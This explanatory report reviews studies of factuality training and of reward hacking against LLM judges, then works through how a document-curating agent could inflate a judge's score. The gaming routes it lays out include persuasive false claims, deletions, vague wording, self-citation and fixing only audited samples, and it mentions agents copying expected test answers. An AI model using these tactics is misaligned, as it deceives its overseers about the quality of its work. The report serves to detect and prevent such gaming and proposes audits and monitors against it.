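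This was arguably an unfair test of FAITH, because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers. Amatya and colleagues respond that the paper presents FAITH as a general method for making language models more factual. A three-word biography is useless, but the share of supported claims alone would not show that. Chen and colleagues' formula reduces this problem, because a response with a single supported claim scores only 1/2.

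Amatya and colleagues also left out FAITH's last stage, in which a second model corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages, because they didn't have its training data in time. In Dong and colleagues' results, the full system gained about ten points over the first training stage, but only 1.2 without the last stage. Amatya and colleagues' version gained 0.3 points. Most of the published improvement therefore seems to come from the Wikipedia corrections, not the reward.

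### Five methods on the same test

The original papers used different models, questions and scores, so nobody could compare their results directly. Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions), 495 requests for biographies, and 253 general requests for information. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore graded the long ones.

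| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: claims per answer | Biographies: claims supported | General requests: claims supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
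| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the improvements in the table is statistically significant. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO answered 18 more questions correctly than the base model, but it also gave 380 more wrong answers because it declined far fewer questions. FLAME instead attempted fewer questions, which raised its accuracy on those it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

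FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA because of the first stage of training, when they learned from example answers, and not because of the factuality rewards. Both models had already dropped to about their final scores by the end of that stage. Across the methods with such a stage, the reward-based training that followed changed accuracy on the short questions by less than one point.

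Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each other's rewards, leaving out FAITH's one-word answers. FLAME's reward gave the base model's answers a higher score than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward favoured FactGRPO's answers, but only because all the other models failed its format check, which requires a marked section of reasoning before the answer. If a company changed its model and saw FactGRPO's reward jump, it might mistake a change of format for a gain in accuracy.

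### Published gains and a smaller training budget

Chen and colleagues reported a much better result for their method. Across six sets of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. In one example, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The base model made up a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model's answer was less specific but more reliable. It left out both details, gave the hospital's address, and described the emergency department only as one of the city's busiest.

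Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell, whereas Chen and colleagues reported an increase.

The average reward also barely changed, rising from 0.704 in the first fifth of the run to 0.718 in the last. This is the main reason not to treat the result as a refutation, because the experiment can't show whether a model that did learn to score well would give more factual answers or more filler. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the run tests what a tenth of the budget achieves rather than the method itself.

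Their version of FLAME in the common test also differed from the original in a way that may matter, because it learned partly from answers written by a different, larger model. Lin and colleagues had found that a model should learn from its own answers. In a separate test closer to the original setup, with a model of 70 billion parameters, FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher than those of a model with standard training, compared with a published gain of 5.6 points. But an LLM judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper, so the test did not support the claim that the method doesn't reduce helpfulness.

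The clearest success was the trained model that FactAlign's developers released. In a test on 190 requests, its unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, while its supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Filler could explain part of this result, but shorter answers and refusals cannot. Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gain when they trained a smaller model themselves, but they left out a set of general training examples that the original method includes.

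Neither side has settled whether the better scores mean truer answers. Chen and colleagues used one set of models to run VeriScore during training and another for the final test, so the model is less likely to have learned only one checker's quirks. But both versions split answers into claims and searched the web in the same way, so they would probably share many errors. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers because of an estimated cost of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 400 answers would cost $1,600.

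### How much the score depends on the checker

Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies a second time, using each person's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that give long answers, and from 35.1% to 14.0% for the base model. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the other claims may well be true, since a short article leaves out most of a person's life.

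FLAME and FactGRPO also moved in the ranking, from just below the base model to just above it, and FactGRPO's lead became statistically significant. Changing the evidence affected the scores more than most of the training methods did.

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Replacing GPT-4o with another LLM judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, but the large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

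VeriScore can also combine the share supported with a measure of completeness, S / K, where K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), K is the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers to that type of question, so a model's score depends on which other models the researchers tested. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO's combined score for biographies was slightly but significantly higher than the base model's, 0.342 to 0.325. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23, the difference was no longer significant.

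Two of the researchers checked VeriScore's verdicts by independently labelling 300 claims without seeing those verdicts. They judged whether the search results supported each claim, and agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. Both noted that 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. The reported figures imply that VeriScore rejected about 80 of the claims they agreed on, so the 65% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

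When both people agreed on a verdict, VeriScore matched it 84% of the time, more often than the two people matched each other. This doesn't show that VeriScore is better than a person, because leaving out the disputed claims makes the test easier. The labels also depend on the evidence that the search returned, so the audit measures how well VeriScore judges claims against that evidence, not how many of the claims are true.

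The error rates give a rough idea of how far the score can be from the true level of support. If VeriScore accepts 40 of 100 claims, about 39 of those have support, but so do about 21 of the 60 it rejects, so the true level of support is about 60% rather than 40%. Its sensitivity would be about 65% and its specificity 97%, so it errs in the opposite direction from a judge that accepts any plausible claim.

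In this example, a model rewarded by a strict checker could raise its score by as much as 20 points by choosing facts that a search confirms easily, without making its answers any truer. This is possible even though a strict checker seems safer as a reward because it rarely passes false claims. If a company's checker searched the company's own pages, an AI writer rewarded for making claims the checker could confirm would also have a reason to leave out any new rule that nobody had yet written down elsewhere.

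## How an agent that edits a knowledge base can raise its score without making it more accurate

Unlike the language models in the factuality experiments, a curating agent changes documents that employees already use, and the judge sometimes consults those same documents as evidence. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained such an agent on a judge's score and had experts check the documents before and after. The closest evidence comes from models that solved maths problems, followed instructions or answered health questions, so applying it to a company's documents is an inference.

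### Why training favours edits that only persuade the judge

Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat edits that scored well, whatever the reason for their scores. If one version of a page scored well because the agent looked up the current refund limit in a finance record, the agent will look up records more often. If another version scored well because it stated the old limit more confidently, the agent will write more confidently. This can happen without the agent knowing that the old limit is wrong or intending to deceive anyone.

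The judge in the business-document example accepts 95% of true claims (its sensitivity) and rejects 60% of false ones (its specificity). In the example repository, it rejects 10,320 of the 17,200 false claims and accepts the other 6,880. If the agent corrects one of the rejected claims, the judge accepts the correction 95% of the time. If the agent instead rewords the claim until the judge accepts it, the reward is at least as large, and the agent doesn't have to find out the truth. Correcting a false claim that the judge already accepts slightly lowers the expected score, because the judge rejects 5% of true claims, so the agent has no incentive to fix those errors.

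The same thing can happen without any training, as in Wahi's loop, if the agent repeatedly revises a page in response to the judge's comments. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the score could keep rising while the true quality fell.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, the model exploits surface features such as length or tone. At the most serious level, it changes the environment it is evaluated in, for example by rewriting the tests. Most AI systems would have to go outside their task to do this, but a curating agent may do it as part of its normal work, because a judge that searches the company's pages for evidence will find pages the agent has edited.

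### Wrong maths answers that the judge accepted

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school maths word problems. The reward was an LLM judge's confidence that the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, much as a company's judge might see a claim but not the payroll record. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge and measured accuracy on 200 problems the models had not trained on.

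The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations that have a record of its verdicts, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. The table shows five of the combinations and two control runs, in which Wang rewarded correct answers directly.

| Model | Judge | Correct answers before | Correct answers after 150 steps | Judge accepted before | Judge accepted after 150 steps |
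|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo, 1 billion | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| 0.5 billion | None (control) | 33% | 32% | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | None (control) | 61% | 65% | – | – |

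In the control runs, Wang rewarded correct answers. The 1.5-billion model then gained 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their scores. The smaller model made no clear gain even with the correct reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. But its accuracy didn't collapse in the control run, so the falls to 25% and 2% do seem to come from the judges.

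The answers that misled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. In a company's documents, the equivalent would be a well-written procedure with one wrong number.

The models also appeared to improve during training. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct answers in the smaller model's training attempts rose from 23% to 47%. These attempts included some randomness, and in the cases Wang checked, the rise came mostly from the model giving its most common answer more consistently. Its most common answers were hardly more accurate than before. A company that measured only its agent's training attempts could also mistake greater consistency for greater accuracy.

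Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers later, and within each family of models the larger judge did better. But size alone was a poor guide, since late in training, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers. These results come from one task and a single author, who directed an AI model that ran the computations and wrote the text. The models are also far smaller than those a company would use.

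### Which of a judge's weaknesses a model finds

A judge can have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many LLM judges, including leading commercial ones, sometimes accepted answers without any content. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether it is possible to predict which of these weaknesses a model will exploit first. They calculated a number they call exposure:

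exposure = how often the model writes a kind of answer × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to occasionally give each of 14 known kinds of empty answer. They then trained it further on maths problems against seven different judges, in 36 main runs. In 12 runs, the model began to exploit one of the 14 kinds. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six.

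Suppose a curating agent makes 1,000 edits that leave a claim false, of which 100 add a citation and 10 add a legal phrase. The judge accepts 30% of the claims with a citation and 90% of those with a legal phrase. The agent receives 30 rewards for citations and 9 for legal phrases, so it will probably learn to add citations first, even though a legal phrase is more likely to get a false claim accepted. To find out before training which habit the agent is likely to learn first, a company could have experts check a sample of its edits.

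A judge that scores better on ordinary tests may still be easier to exploit. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Blocking a single weakness didn't help much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the kind of answer the model had used to exploit the judge before, but the model started using another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

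Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and if a share q of them pass, each passing answer receives a training signal of

√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q)).

If one of the eight passes, the signal is about 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six pass. An empty answer that the judge accepts therefore has more influence when most other answers fail. In a knowledge base, the hard cases may be claims that the agent cannot check, such as a rule that only the payroll office knows. If seven versions of such a claim fail and one passes, the agent receives a strong signal to repeat whatever it changed in that version, which may have been only the wording.

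The main weakness of this experiment is that Lyu and colleagues first had to teach the model to give empty answers. Without this step, the model gave them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs with an untaught model showed no exploitation. The result supports their account of which weakness a model finds first, but it doesn't show how often models find one unaided.

### A judge with a known bias

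In a real company, nobody can see how much of a rising score comes from better documents. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the source of a rising score visible by adding a known bias to a judge. The judge graded answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the researchers added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise for itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total score and tracked the original score separately.

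The researchers tried each of the four biases on an instruction-following task and a health task. In six of the eight combinations, the total score kept rising while the original score stalled or fell, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. On a separate health test, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. With the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. With the bonuses for particular words and blessings, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than before training but worse than without a bias. A company could therefore see a real improvement that is much smaller than an unbiased reward would have produced.

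The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if, early in training, that feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Particular words met this condition or nearly met it, and the model exploited them within about 120 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took at least 460 steps to exploit it. In a company's documents, accurate pages may be more likely than inaccurate ones to name the responsible department and give a recent review date. An agent could learn early to add both to every page, including the inaccurate ones.

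The researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus, so the experiment shows how a bias affects training but doesn't measure how common such biases are. But larger models also take shortcuts when available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven recent AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts to a higher score. Two LLM judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, with rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across agents. An extra rule in the instructions lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

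### When the score helps at first

Optimising an imperfect score can improve the true result for a while. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which stood in for the true result, first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

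When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the change in the true score followed the formula

true gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α / (2β). At twice that distance it is zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original ones. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in preference training without a separate reward model. How the best stopping point depends on the amount of human preference data is less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments produced no formula for it.

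A curating agent might follow the same course, first correcting obvious mistakes and then learning to make edits that only raise the judge's score. The company could benefit from the early edits if it stopped the agent in time. But the score rises in both phases, so the company would need a separate measurement of accuracy to know when to stop.

### Whether training can mislead people too

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people reading the edited pages might not notice such a change. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on rewards that imitate people's ratings. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they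 could consult the passage or run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong results that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' results after training, but the share of correct results hardly changed. The trained models supported their false answers with more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

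Later work has put these findings in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but it remains unclear how much ordinary training leads models to do this in practice.

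The original study wouldn't settle the question for a company's experts, because the people who judged its answers worked under time limits and were experienced readers and programming students rather than specialists in the subject. But an expert who only reads an edited page is relying, like the judge, on whether the text seems right. The audit's protection comes from having the expert look up the payroll record, because the page's wording doesn't affect what the expert finds there.

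### How an old calibration makes the error larger

Suppose the agent rewrites false claims in the example repository so persuasively that the judge's specificity falls from 60% to 20%, while its sensitivity stays at 95%. The agent corrects nothing. The judge now accepts 13,760 of the 17,200 false claims instead of 6,880, and

judged accuracy = 0.828 × 0.95 + 0.172 × 0.80 = 92.4%,

up from 85.5%. True accuracy is still 82.8%. A fall this large is plausible for some judges. When Wang trained the 1.5-billion model against the 3-billion Qwen judge, that judge's specificity fell from 64% to 22%.

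Correcting the judge's score with the error rates from before the agent started work makes the estimate worse, as in the earlier example of outdated error rates:

accuracy = (0.924 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 95.3%.

With the old error rates, the formula counts the entire rise as corrected claims. An honest agent would have had to correct about 12,500 false claims to raise the judge's score this much. If the error rates came from a sample of 400 claims, the rewriting would also narrow the margin of error from ±5.1 points to ±4.2, so the company would be more confident in an estimate that is 12.5 points too high.

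| Method | Estimate after the rewriting | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's raw score | 92.4% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, old error rates | 95.3% | ±4.2 points |
| Difference estimator, old expert labels | 89.7% | ±3.2 points |
| Difference estimator, 400 new expert checks | 82.8% | ±4.0 points |
| Experts alone, 400 new checks | 82.8% | ±3.7 points |

The margins of error cover only chance differences in the sample, not a change in the judge. Even with new labels, the difference estimator is now slightly less precise than an estimate from the experts' labels alone, because the judge disagrees with the experts so often.

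The company can use a smaller sample to check whether the judge has started to miss more false claims. Among 100 randomly chosen claims, about 17 would be false. The judge would have rejected about ten of these before the rewriting and would reject three or four afterwards. If the company investigated whenever the judge rejected five or fewer of 17 false claims, it would detect this drop about nine times in ten. If the judge's rejection rate had not changed, the company would get a false alarm about one time in a hundred. Experts would need 25 hours to check the 100 claims at 15 minutes each.

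An agent that knows in advance which claims the experts will check can raise its score by correcting only those. If it corrected just the 69 or so false claims in a sample of 400, its measured accuracy would be 100%, but the accuracy of the whole repository would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. In some of Wahi's early contract tests, agents searched their working folders, found saved results from previous tests and copied the expected answers. A company can prevent this by drawing the sample after the agent has finished and storing the experts' labels where the agent can't access them.

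### Deleting claims

Persuasive rewriting leaves true accuracy unchanged, so an expert audit exposes it. But deletion can raise true accuracy while making the documents less useful. Suppose the agent deletes half of the project notes at random. This removes 6,000 false claims and 14,000 true ones, leaving 68,800 true claims out of 80,000. True accuracy rises to 86.0%, and an audit would correctly show the increase.

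| Deletion | Claims left | True claims lost | True accuracy | Judged accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100,000 | 0 | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| Half of the project notes, at random | 80,000 | 14,000 | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| All project notes | 60,000 | 28,000 | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| Every claim the judge rejects | 85,540 | 4,140 | 92.0% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the judge would repeat its earlier verdicts. Deleting every claim it rejects removes 10,320 false claims but also 4,140 true ones, which some companies might consider worthwhile. But the judge accepts all the claims that remain, including 6,880 false ones. The agent's score is therefore 100%, and it has nothing more to gain by looking for them.

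To measure what the agent has deleted, the company needs a sample from before the edits as well as one from after. The experts could search the edited documents for each of the 331 or so true claims in the original sample of 400. If the agent had deleted half of the project notes, about 56 of those claims would be missing, assuming there were no copies elsewhere. The company could then report that accuracy had risen by 3.2 points and that 17% of the true claims (plus or minus about 4 points) had disappeared.

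Some deletions are useful, such as removing the catering arrangements for a project that ended six years ago. A measure that penalised every lost claim equally would encourage the agent to keep everything. If the company rewarded the number of true claims, the agent could raise its score by adding filler. Someone who uses the documents would have to decide which of the missing claims matter, ideally without knowing whether the agent or an employee removed them.

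### Vaguer wording

An agent can also make a false claim true by removing information. If a page wrongly gives the refund limit as $5,000, the agent could replace that claim with "limits apply to some refunds". This is true, and it doesn't conflict with another page that gives the correct limit of $500. Both the judge and the experts would accept it, but an employee who needs the limit wouldn't find it on the page.

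If the agent did this to 10,000 of the false claims in the example repository, true accuracy would rise from 82.8% to 92.8%. Readers would benefit from no longer seeing 10,000 wrong statements, but nobody would have found the correct information. Checking whether old true claims survive wouldn't reveal this problem, because the original claims were false.

Experts could detect this by marking each fact on the list of required facts suggested earlier as right, wrong or missing. The refund limit would change from wrong to missing. The company could score a missing fact above a wrong one but below a right one. As with KnowRL's reward for declining to answer, the exact scores would affect whether the agent guessed or stayed vague.

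### Copying one version over another

In the earlier example of 40,000 claims in pairs, about 6,300 of the 20,000 pairs conflict. In about 5,700 of these, one claim is true and the other is false. Suppose an agent rewarded for removing contradictions picks one claim at random from each conflicting pair and copies it over the other. On average, both claims become true in half of those 5,700 pairs and false in the other half, so the number of false claims doesn't change. Accuracy stays at 82.8%, but a consistency check that flagged about 6,300 pairs now flags none.

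The judge could help the agent choose. If the agent keeps the claim that the judge accepts, and chooses at random when the judge gives both claims the same verdict, it will choose correctly with probability

(1 + J) / 2,

where J is Youden's index, provided that the judge's errors on the two claims are independent. With the original judge, J is 0.55, so the agent chooses correctly 77.5% of the time and raises the repository's accuracy to about 85.9%. Once specificity has fallen to 20%, J is 0.15 and the agent chooses correctly only 57.5% of the time. Accuracy then rises to just 83.7%. An agent that has learned to persuade the judge therefore also makes it less useful for settling conflicts.

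Keeping the old versions would let the company reverse a wrong choice. The company could also have experts settle a random sample of the conflicts the agent removed. If the agent was right in only about half of them, the drop in contradictions is not evidence that accuracy improved.

### Citing pages that the agent wrote

A judge may check a claim by searching the company's documents for support. Suppose the agent writes on one page that refunds take 30 days, then repeats this in the customer-service handbook and cites the first page. The judge finds two pages that agree, and a consistency check finds no conflict. But the second page adds no independent evidence, and the finance team may actually take 60 days.

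The closest published example involves an agent that answers questions by querying a knowledge graph. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that during one kind of training, the agent began to invent query results, and the model that evaluated its work couldn't distinguish them from real ones. When asked who directed *Inception*, the agent produced a list that included Barack Obama and Albert Einstein as well as the real director, Christopher Nolan, then described the others as co-directors. This agent didn't edit the graph, so its inventions didn't remain there. An agent that edits a knowledge base could leave its inventions in the documents, where they could serve as evidence the next time the judge graded a related page.

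The company could reduce this risk by recording who wrote each passage and excluding the agent's text from the judge's evidence. It would also have to exclude text that employees had copied from the agent's pages, which is harder to trace.

The next table summarises how each kind of edit would probably affect the results of the three methods, assuming the experts check claims against original records.

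| Edit | Consistency check | LLM judge | Expert audit of the edited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive false claims | No change | Score rises | Shows that accuracy hasn't changed |
| Random deletion of project notes | Probably fewer conflicts | Score rises | Shows higher accuracy but not the lost claims |
| Vaguer wording | Fewer conflicts | Score rises | Shows higher accuracy but not the missing facts |
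| Copying one version at random | No conflicts left | About the same score | Shows that accuracy hasn't changed |
| Citing the agent's own pages | No new conflict | Score rises if the judge searches those pages | Shows that the claims are false |

### Adding judges and comparing early and late edits

Adding judges that use the same model may be a poor substitute for new expert checks, even if it is cheaper. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested groups of such judges that decided by majority vote. With one, three and five votes from a small Qwen model, accuracy on a standard test was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. The extra votes added little because the judges made nearly all the same mistakes.

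Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, but they can still share preferences. In the experiment with the biased judge, some models that had exploited the bias scored almost as well as before on a general test graded by another LLM. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the other LLM rewarded the same features.

The researchers had more success with an AI agent that looked for changes during training. It had access to the tasks, outputs and scores, but not the bias or the original score. It compared early outputs with late ones to find a feature that had become more common, then searched for the step where the increase began. Its best version came within 16 steps of the researchers' own estimate of that step in five of the six runs, and within 82 in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the problem in three runs.

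A company could compare a curating agent's first thousand edits with its latest thousand in the same way. If citations, deletions or phrases such as "in most cases" had become much more common, the experts would know where to look, although the agent might have good reasons for any of these changes.

Such a comparison matters more if the agent repeatedly edits the same pages. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models on an LLM judge's verdicts and found that when a model returned to the same questions, it developed wrong answers that the judge rewarded, but these errors did not spread to other questions. This is fairly reassuring for a model that will answer new questions, but less so for a curating agent, because employees will read the pages it trains on.
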